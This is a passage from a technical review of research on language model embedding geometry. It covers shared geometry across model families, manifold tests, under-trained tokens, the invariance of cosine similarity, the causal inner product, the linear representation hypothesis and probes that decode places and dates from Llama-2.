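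For RoBERTa, this rules out the claim that the rows are placeholders or hold only grammar and spelling, but it leaves open a milder eliminativism, on which the table holds meaning that the later layers could do without. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models "still require a lexical store", but a cluster analysis can only show that the store exists. Testing whether a model requires it would take other experiments, such as training with a frozen table that carries no meaning. The study also provides little evidence about human speakers, although Grindrod, in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the transformer suggests a new theory of how context and word meaning interact.

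### Shared geometry across models

The models in one family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, use the same tokens but have rows of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the rows entry by entry. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared the tokens' relative positions instead. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each model, and correlated the results between models.

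The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output tables, however, and only the output tables resembled those of the rest of the family. Lopardo and colleagues had found that a table used for both input and output mostly takes the shape of an output table, so the geometry these models share may largely reflect next-token prediction. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations with one another, which Lee and colleagues could not explain. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, hardly changed the Llama 3 tables.

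Local neighbourhoods were similar across more models. Lee and colleagues approximated each row as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one. For example, "Tuesday" might be half "Monday" and half "Wednesday". Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole table does not change these weights, so they can be compared across models. The weights were very similar for most tokens, even in Gemma 2 and in the separate input tables of Llama 3. Two models can therefore group the same tokens together but arrange the groups differently.

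Lee and colleagues also estimated the dimension of a token's neighbourhood by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, the count was 508 for "56", whose neighbours include "57" and "58", and 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have nothing in common. Random vectors averaged 605. Low counts seem to go with coherent neighbourhoods, but the relationship is loose. The count for "Nissan" was 599, just below the random average, although its neighbours are all car makers. The count for "Pharma" was 613, above the random average, although its neighbours include "Drug" and "Doctors".

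The shared geometry has a practical use. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map, A, from the output vectors of one model to those of another, and used it to carry a steering vector v across:

new activation = old activation + layer output + αAv

where α sets the strength. They moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion. They measured how often the larger model then chose the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases the curves followed those of the larger model's own steering vectors. Vectors against toxic language also transferred between GPT-2 models.

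The method works on activations even though its map comes from weights. Lee and colleagues argue that this is because a vector added to the residual stream halfway through the model can still reach the output table and raise the scores of the tokens it resembles. Both before and after the transfer, the vector for short-sighted choices lay near "simpler" and "immediate", and its opposite lay near "wait".

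*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already transferred a steering matrix between models using a linear map between their word embeddings. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used Lee and colleagues' method to transfer a probe's direction from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model.

Some take such similarities as support for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the proposal that large models converge on the same representations. But models in the same family probably share most of their training text, and the shared text statistics would make their embedding tables similar even if the models had not converged on anything beyond the text.

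### Testing for a smooth surface

Lee and colleagues suggest that token embeddings lie near a manifold with fewer dimensions than the full space, and many methods of analysis rely on this assumption. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the assumption in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*.

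The test counts how many points lie within a radius r of a given point. If the points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a surface it quadruples the count, and in d dimensions the count grows as rᵈ. The slope of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is therefore the dimension, and on a manifold it should stay constant over short distances.

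Robinson and colleagues use "fiber bundle" to mean a structure looser than a manifold that allows for two scales. On a long, narrow strip of paper, for example, a small circle covers a two-dimensional patch, while a circle much wider than the strip covers something close to a line. The slope can therefore fall from 2 to 1 as the radius grows, but it can't rise. A significant change of slope at a token is evidence against a manifold, and if the change is a rise, it is also evidence against a fiber bundle.

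| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fiber bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a single genuine failure is enough to rule one out. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about this many failures. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. The strongest manifold rejection in each model remains significant even after a second correction for every token in the vocabulary. The fiber-bundle rejections in Llemma and Mistral would not, so they hold only if the reported p-values are already corrected.

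The estimated dimension also varies a lot within a model. Over short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of tokens had a dimension of 20 or less and another quarter had 531 or more. This spread fits poorly with any single smooth surface, although Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp curves could produce the same rejections.

The researchers think words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities, and cite "affect", "monitor" and "wins" as examples. But GPT-2's list also includes "laughable", "Malaysian" and "Thankfully", which are hardly ambiguous. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but their lists are almost entirely different. The researchers attribute this to training, but noise would also produce different lists.

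From these results they infer that a prompt containing an irregular token will get less stable answers than a prompt with the same meaning that lacks one. Their argument rests on a theorem. Let w be the number of tokens in the context window, ℓ the width of the model and d the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the token vectors. If one collects m tokens of output, where

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

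then for a "generic" transformer, meaning almost any setting of the weights, the irregularities carry through to the output. With their short-distance estimate of d = 48, Mistral meets the condition after 97 tokens. GPT-2 would need 1,038, which is more than its window of 1,024.

Robinson and colleagues did not measure the instability on actual prompts. Training does not pick weights at random, so a trained model could be an exception to the theorem. An ordinary prompt also uses only the rows, not the points between them, and it isn't obvious why a kink in the space around a row would make the answers vary. The link to unstable responses is a hypothesis that would be fairly easy to test.

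### Under-trained tokens

A row can only acquire meaning if its token occurs in the training text, and some tokens almost never do. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. One such rare token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-2's vocabulary, which several later models reuse. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) recounts how a clustering experiment on the open model GPT-J turned up this token and others like it in early 2023. GPT-3 and ChatGPT often failed to repeat these tokens when asked. An update that February mostly fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

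*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how to use a model's weights to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training data. When the input and output embeddings are separate matrices, training changes a token's input row only when the token appears, apart from weight decay, which shrinks it. Very short input rows therefore suggest such tokens. Output vectors change at every training step, because each step lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. The vectors of tokens that never come next therefore move in a similar direction. In a tied model, which uses one matrix for both input and output, one can look for rows that point the same way as those of known unused tokens.

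Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo, whose training data is public, their indicators correlated with how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest to the most common. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's tokens, 191 met the criterion, and 175 of those were in the most suspicious 2%.

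In most models, between 0.1 and 1% of the vocabulary were confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B had 10. Its developers built the tokenizer from the same data they trained the model on. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178.

Google's Gemma team corrected a tokenizer error after Land and Bartolo reported it. Lee and colleagues later compared the neighbourhoods of tokens between models and found that some tokens had a similarity of zero. They suspect that these tokens are under-trained and that their rows are still close to their random starting values. Any average over a whole vocabulary includes some such rows.

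### Asking GPT-J to define points that are not tokens

The embedding space also contains points that belong to no token, and researchers can feed these to a model as if they were words. The idea came from work on spelling. Linear probes on GPT-J's embedding table could identify a token's first letter 98% of the time, and subtracting the matching direction from a token's row could make the model name the wrong letter. After moderate subtractions from the row for "hatred", GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, but after larger ones it defined it as "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

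The same thing happened when mwatkins pushed rows in random directions. He therefore sampled points at set distances from the centroid, the average of all token embeddings, and asked GPT-J for a typical definition of each. Real tokens lie at a distance of about 1. Up to that distance, the answers were mostly about people who do or don't belong to groups. Between roughly 2 and 200, many answers described small, round, flat or pointed things, with the greatest variety at 5 to 10. Beyond 500, answers about group membership reappeared. He called the pattern a crude and bizarre ontology and said he could not explain it.

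Much of this probably comes from the prompt. When mwatkins asked what the word meant "according to the dictionary", about 90% of the answers closest to the centroid were "'to be' or 'to become'". When he left the quotation marks empty in a similar prompt, the answer was "A person who is a member of a group." This seems to be GPT-J's default definition when the vector provides no usable information. In a comment on the sequel, *Mapping the semantic void II* (mwatkins, 2024), a reader notes that very long and very short versions of a token's vector get nearly the same nonsense definition, whatever the token, which is consistent with this.

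A further post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, extended the experiment to fifteen other open models from four families, and many of the same odd definitions appeared. If these definitions are defaults, the overlap is less surprising, because models trained on similar text should have similar defaults. The variety of definitions at middle distances still lacks a good explanation. Several readers suspected layer normalization, since it discards a vector's length, but nobody in the discussion worked out what that explanation would predict.

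GPT-J's token embeddings almost all have a length of about 2 and lie about 1 from their centroid, which is itself 1.72 from the origin. Random points in 4,096 dimensions show the same pattern because random directions there are nearly at right angles, as readers pointed out after the distances seemed to place the tokens in a peculiar ring-shaped region. By Pythagoras, an embedding's length should be √(1.72² + 1²), or 1.99, and the distance between two embeddings should be √2, or 1.41, close to the measured average of 1.42.

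The position of the centroid is harder to explain. In GPT-J, every row shares a large common component, so the centroid is far from the origin. It would be close to the origin if the rows pointed in all directions equally. The shared component also gives two random tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.75, even if their meanings are unrelated.

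## Whether distances and angles between vectors are well defined

Most of the measurements described so far use cosine similarity or distance. But a language model's predictions depend on the dot products of activations with unembedding vectors, and many different sets of vectors give the same dot products. The angles and distances between vectors can differ quite a lot from one set to another.

### What the output scores fix

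Let h be the final activation and u the unembedding vector of a token, so that the token's score is h · u. Take any invertible matrix A. Replace h with Ah, and replace every u with A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

(Ah) · (A⁻ᵀu) = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀu = h · u

so every score stays the same. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A⁻ᵀ then has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

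| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| h | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| u₁ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| u₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Score of token 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of token 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between u₁ and u₂ | 0 | −0.71 |
| Distance between u₁ and u₂ | 1.41 | 2.24 |

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes this argument and also points out that adding the same vector to every unembedding vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. The addition changes every score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. For example, adding (10, 10) to the original u₁ and u₂ changes the scores from 2 and 1 to 32 and 31, and the cosine between the two vectors from 0 to 0.995.

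Some structure is the same even in models whose distances and angles differ. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studied models that give identical next-token probabilities. If two such models have the same width, and their activations and the differences between their unembedding vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates the vectors of one to those of the other. Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is also parallel in the other.

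Without the spanning condition, parallel steps between activations in one model may not be parallel in an equivalent model. For instance, if all the unembedding vectors have the same third coordinate, the third coordinate of an activation has no effect on the probabilities, so equivalent models can differ in it freely. Marconato and colleagues show that a more limited equivalence still holds between the parts of the vectors that affect the output.

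### What the architecture allows

The argument depends on being able to transform h freely. In a trained transformer, h comes from the residual stream, and there is no weight matrix between the last normalization step and the unembedding matrix that could hold an arbitrary A. Changing the angles would require transforming the whole stream, and normalization rules out most such transformations.

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The matrix A in the example would change the effect of the division because it lengthens some vectors more than others, whereas a rotation preserves all lengths. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the residual stream of such a model can be rotated without changing the output, by applying the rotation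 to the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the stream, and reversing it in every matrix that reads from the stream. They compressed models by rotating the stream onto its principal components and removing the smallest ones. This cut up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

The gains complicate this, because multiplying coordinates by different numbers and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore absorb the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) worked out that if the gains stay where they are, and no two coordinates have identical gains in every layer, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. He found no such pair in five public models. With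 LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of a vector's entries, one can reorder the coordinates but only flip all their signs together. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the logits changed by 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models altered the outputs by about 0.0001 at most.

All these operations preserve cosines, which answers the invariance argument in a model with RMSNorm for the rows of the embedding table and for residual-stream activations from the same layer. In an untied model, however, only the ratios between distances are fixed, because one can double the embedding table and everything the layers write to the stream, and the normalization removes the factor of two.

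Cosines between unembedding vectors are also ambiguous, because they depend on whether the gains of the last normalization are absorbed into the vectors. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the gains are 3 and 1, absorbing them gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. The model computes the same function either way. The second version is arguably better to measure, since it applies directly to the normalized stream, but studies that use the stored matrix measure the first.

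The reply fails altogether inside an attention head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that attention depends only on products of queries and keys. Transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves attention unchanged, as with h and u. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. This restricts the allowed transformations, but one can still rescale each pair separately, which changes the cosines.

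This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys with high cosine similarity to others. Two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine with the average squared change in attention scores when one key takes the place of another:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q

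The transformation does not change this measure. They dispute that cosines between keys can explain why KeyDiff works, not that it works in practice.

Another reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles between its vectors are facts about that set. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that these are facts about the weights and the training procedure together, so researchers need to show that they recur across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Lee, Weber and colleagues found similar cosines within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, which is evidence of such recurrence, but the low correlations within Gemma 2 are evidence against a general claim.

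### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule, such as the dot product, that determines lengths and angles. It can be well defined without capturing anything of interest, so Park and colleagues design theirs around concepts that can vary independently, which they call "causally separable". English–French and male–female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of language and gender. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both languages at once. A causal inner product puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

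Finding one by listing thousands of concepts would be impractical. The researchers instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its position on one concept is unrelated to its position on a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then derive a family of inner products from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The simplest member is

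⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

The derivation leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to one and acknowledge that they have no principled reason for this choice.

This product equals the ordinary dot product of the vectors after "whitening", which means multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

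The product also solves the invariance problem, because it has the same value for every equivalent version of the unembedding vectors. Replacing every u with A⁻ᵀu changes Σ⁻¹ to AΣ⁻¹Aᵀ, and the changes cancel. This holds whether or not one accepts the causal interpretation.

Park and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and translations. For each concept they averaged the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen", leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference pointed the same way as the average. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Most concept directions were nearly at right angles to one another, apart from groups of related concepts such as the verb forms and the language pairs. The researchers also used the product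 to derive directions for steering the model.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening makes almost any directions nearly orthogonal. They applied the method of a follow-up paper on hierarchies such as animal and mammal to some unsuitable cases:

- Words for joy should have negative values on a "sadness" axis, but they clustered around zero.
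- Categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave the same pattern as real ones.
- So did a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

High dimensionality is much of the reason that whitened vectors are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at Llama-2 7B's width of 4,096. Whitening removes the large shared directions that would otherwise make the cosines between real vectors differ from those between random ones.

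One commenter questioned the nonsense test because the method computes the "animal" axis partly from the mammal words, and the made-up categories overlap in the same way. This gave no reason to expect the two plots to differ. The objection weakens the test, but it also makes the original plot less informative.

The groups of related concepts in Llama-2 are harder to attribute to chance, since random directions would not form them. Simple arithmetic may still explain part of the language group. If the same words are used for each pair of languages, the step from French to German plus the step from German to Spanish equals the step from French to Spanish, so the three directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

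Kozlowski and colleagues object to whitening for a different reason. When they whitened the embedding tables before scoring words on their 28 scales, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between directions such as soft–hard and kind–cruel carries meaning and that whitening removes it. But whitening also stretches the embeddings along directions in which tokens hardly vary, so added noise may account for some of the drop.

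Park and colleagues want a metric that helps them change one concept without disturbing others. Something can be soft and cruel, so for this purpose the directions for softness and kindness should be independent. Kozlowski and colleagues want to measure what people associate with a word, so the correlation between softness and kindness is useful to them. The 20% drop is a good reason not to whiten when predicting human ratings, but it doesn't show that whitening is wrong for controlling a model. The causal inner product is still used, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

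### Shared means, word frequency and large coordinates

Ordinary cosines can mislead even where they are well defined. Token vectors are often spread unevenly across directions, a property called anisotropy, and any component they share raises the cosines between them regardless of what the tokens mean.

The simplest case is a shared mean. In GPT-J, it is large enough to give two unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.75. The usual correction is to subtract the mean vector before computing cosines, which reduces a raw cosine of 0.8 there to about 0.21. Yao and colleagues note that this also makes the result independent of any constant added to all the vectors.

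In some models, one can add the same number to every entry of the embedding table without changing any prediction. GPT-2, for example, uses one table for input and output, and LayerNorm subtracts the average entry from the residual stream vector whenever a layer reads it. LayerNorm would therefore remove the added number on the input side, and on the output side the number would shift every token's score equally. A large enough number would bring every raw cosine between token vectors close to 1, so GPT-2's predictions do not determine these cosines.

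Word frequency has a similar effect on a smaller scale. One of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts was the contrast between common and uncommon synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible", and these pairs did share a direction in Llama-2. To see what such a direction can do, let the first two coordinates stand for meaning and the third for rarity:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the first word |
|---|---|---|
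| A rare word | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
| An unrelated rare word | (0, 1, 2) | 0.8 |
| A common synonym | (1, 0, −2) | −0.6 |

Differences in word frequency can make an unrelated word look similar and a synonym look like an opposite. Under-trained tokens are an extreme case, because their output vectors share a direction. One can remove the frequency direction from all vectors before comparing them, but this may also remove some meaning. For example, "terrible" is both stronger and rarer than "bad", so a direction computed from such pairs would mix intensity with frequency.

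A few very large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although they share only the first coordinate. If that coordinate is similarly large for every token, subtracting the mean solves the problem. If it varies a lot between tokens, researchers can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but the cosines then depend on the choice of axes. A rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has no unusually large coordinate. Subtracting the mean and whitening, which makes the variance equal in all directions, both give the same cosines before and after a rotation.

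### Several hypotheses under one name

Many studies of these vectors appeal to the "linear representation hypothesis", roughly the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone. They distinguish three versions:

- The strong version holds that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions.
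- The weak version holds that they represent some features this way.
- The causal version, from Park and colleagues, concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen". It holds that the differences share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

One exception is enough to refute the strong version, and Lee, Canby and colleagues count the circles that models form for days and months as exceptions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it covers only "some" cases, and any counterexample can be said to fall outside them. The proofs behind the causal version apply only to the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

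Yao and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis differently, by the kind of mathematical object that represents a feature. The object may be a step from one vector to another, a readout such as a probe, one term in a sum of features, or a subspace with several dimensions. The finding that months form a circle refutes one version of the hypothesis but is compatible with the subspace version, because a circle lies in a plane.

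Steps and readouts are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers. Suppose a steering vector (a step) and a probe (a readout) are both (0, 1). Under the matrix A from the first example, the steering vector changes like an activation and becomes (1, 1), while the probe changes like an unembedding vector and stays (0, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71, although the model's behaviour has not changed. The cosine between a step and a readout is therefore meaningful only after one has chosen a geometry.

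None of these versions needs an inner product, but much of the usual evidence for them does:

| Quantity | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the centred vectors span | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Length, distance, size of an intervention | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |

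The same choice affects the Platonic representation hypothesis, which claims that models' representations converge. If representations that differ by any linear map count as the same, models at least as wide as the number of test inputs will generally match perfectly, whatever they have learned. Models of different widths will hardly ever match if only rotations are allowed. The hypothesis can't be assessed until its supporters specify which maps they allow.

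Lee, Canby and colleagues want studies to name the model, layer, feature and dataset so that their claims can be tested. Results can change with the exact definition of the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Results can also change with the dataset, as when GloVe vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies but under 30% of a larger one. A study should also state whether it claims that a linear map can recover the feature from the vectors, or that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

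Yao and colleagues add that a study should state which transformations it treats as mere changes of description, what kind of object it extracted and how, and what it claims about that object. These choices can change within a single study. Arditi and colleagues, studying how models refuse requests, estimated one vector, then added it at its full length in one experiment and removed only its direction in another. Both interventions worked, but the vector's length mattered only in the first, so the two results support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

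By these standards, "Gemma 3 represents kindness linearly" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, in the embedding table of the 12-billion-parameter model, human ratings of the 301 survey words have a correlation above a stated threshold with the cosine between each word's row and the kind–cruel direction. Because that claim depends on cosines, it would still hold after a rotation of the table, but not after every linear map. It also covers only what can be recovered from the table. A claim that the model uses the direction would have to specify an intervention and the change in output it should cause.

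## Decoding properties from vectors, and the controls that test it

A linear probe avoids most of the problems with angles and distances, because its weights can compensate for any invertible linear change of coordinates. Probes trained on language model activations have recovered where cities are, when historical figures died and whether a sentence describes pain. But a probe can also succeed because of word associations, quirks of the dataset or its own flexibility, and each of these explanations needs a separate control.

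### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2. They compiled six datasets of names with known positions in space or time. The two largest contain 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They ran each name through the model, saved the residual-stream activation at its last token in every layer, and fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

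Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A has one row of activations per name, Y holds the coordinates or years, W holds the probe's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored the probe on names it was not fitted on, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

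| R² of linear probes | World places | US places | New York places | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved it. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn representations that reflect the real world rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", and concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

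Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose Llama-2 stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then give each direction the latitude of that country and add them up. The result would look like a map, but the geography would come from the labels used to fit the probe. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out and looked at where its places landed. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the country was left out, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that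 the model itself holds the geography, since features that record which larger region a place is in could have the same effect.

### The same decoding from static word vectors

Static word embeddings can be used to test the "superficial statistics" explanation directly, because they contain only information about which words occur together. Barenholtz used the same world places and historical figures, the same split and the same kind of probe, but replaced the activations with averaged static vectors. "Lake Victoria", for example, becomes the average of the vectors for "lake" and "victoria", and no network processes the name. He used vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a later program of the same kind.

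| R² on held-out names | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged static word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Static vectors therefore account for about half the variance in both properties. This is expected if nearby places share more of their vocabulary, as in the derivation by Karkada and colleagues. The GloVe vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places are closer to "mozambican" and "dengue".

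Llama-2's token embeddings, averaged over each name, do about as well as the static vectors, with an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy comes from processing in its layers.

Much of what the probe decodes from the layers also overlaps with the static vectors. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the activations, subtracted the part it predicted, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The subtracted part accounted for at most a third of the variance in the activations, but R² for coordinates decoded from Llama-2 fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors. When he removed the same amount of variance in random directions, or used static vectors for the wrong names, R² hardly changed.

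Averaged word vectors can't tell Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The next comparison covers only the names that have such a vector, 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. These names are easier for every method.

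| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
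| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the entity vectors and Llama-2 differ in R² by no more than the statistical error. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia in R², but their median error is twice as large. Pythia apparently locates most places more accurately but makes larger errors on some. R² squares the errors, so a few very large errors lower it more than many moderate ones.

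The comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways. They are already matched to the right article, which a transformer has to infer from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the main source of the datasets. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed word associations can give an R² of about 0.8, given the correct referent.

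### How much of the map is country membership

A predictor can get a high R² on coordinates by using only the country each town is in. For example, two Italian towns at latitudes 40 and 44 and two Norwegian towns at 60 and 68 have an average latitude of 53, and the squared distances from it add up to 524. If a predictor puts both Italian towns at 42 and both Norwegian towns at 64, its squared errors add up to 40. Its R² is 1 − 40/524, or 0.92, although its predictions don't show which of the two Italian towns is further north.

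Barenholtz did the same calculation for the real dataset. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models' scores. For historical figures, predicting from the century alone gives 1.00 after rounding. Llama-2's R² of 0.88 could therefore come from sorting places into countries imperfectly, without representing their locations any more finely.

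To measure accuracy within countries, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that puts every French town at the centre of France scores 0.

| Correlation within countries | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Llama-2 is clearly ahead, but its ordering within countries is poor. None of the models or word vectors compared ordered historical figures within a century with a correlation above 0.12. This second result is less informative, because Llama-2's median error on death years is almost a century.

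A further experiment by Barenholtz suggests that Llama-2's activations hold more local geography than these numbers indicate. When he removed the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country and fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because, in the full activations, a town's predicted position depends more on its resemblance to places in other countries than on where it lies in its own country. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing an equal share of variance at random. Static word associations therefore explain part of the local ordering in Llama-2, but most of it remains without them.

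When Barenholtz held out whole continents, R² was negative for every set of vectors, meaning that the probes did worse than guessing the places' average position. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When he held out blocks of death years instead, Llama-2 (0.19) and Pythia (0.11) did slightly better than guessing the average, while all the static vectors did worse.

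Holding out a continent is a very hard test. A probe fitted without any places in the Americas has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data, and the median error there for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. A probe that builds up longitude from waves, as Karkada and colleagues describe, also can't be expected to be accurate outside the range it was fitted on, even if the waves form a good map. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes were more accurate when the held-out region was a country whose neighbours were in the data. The failure on continents therefore removes one possible argument for a map in the model, but it doesn't show that the model has no map.

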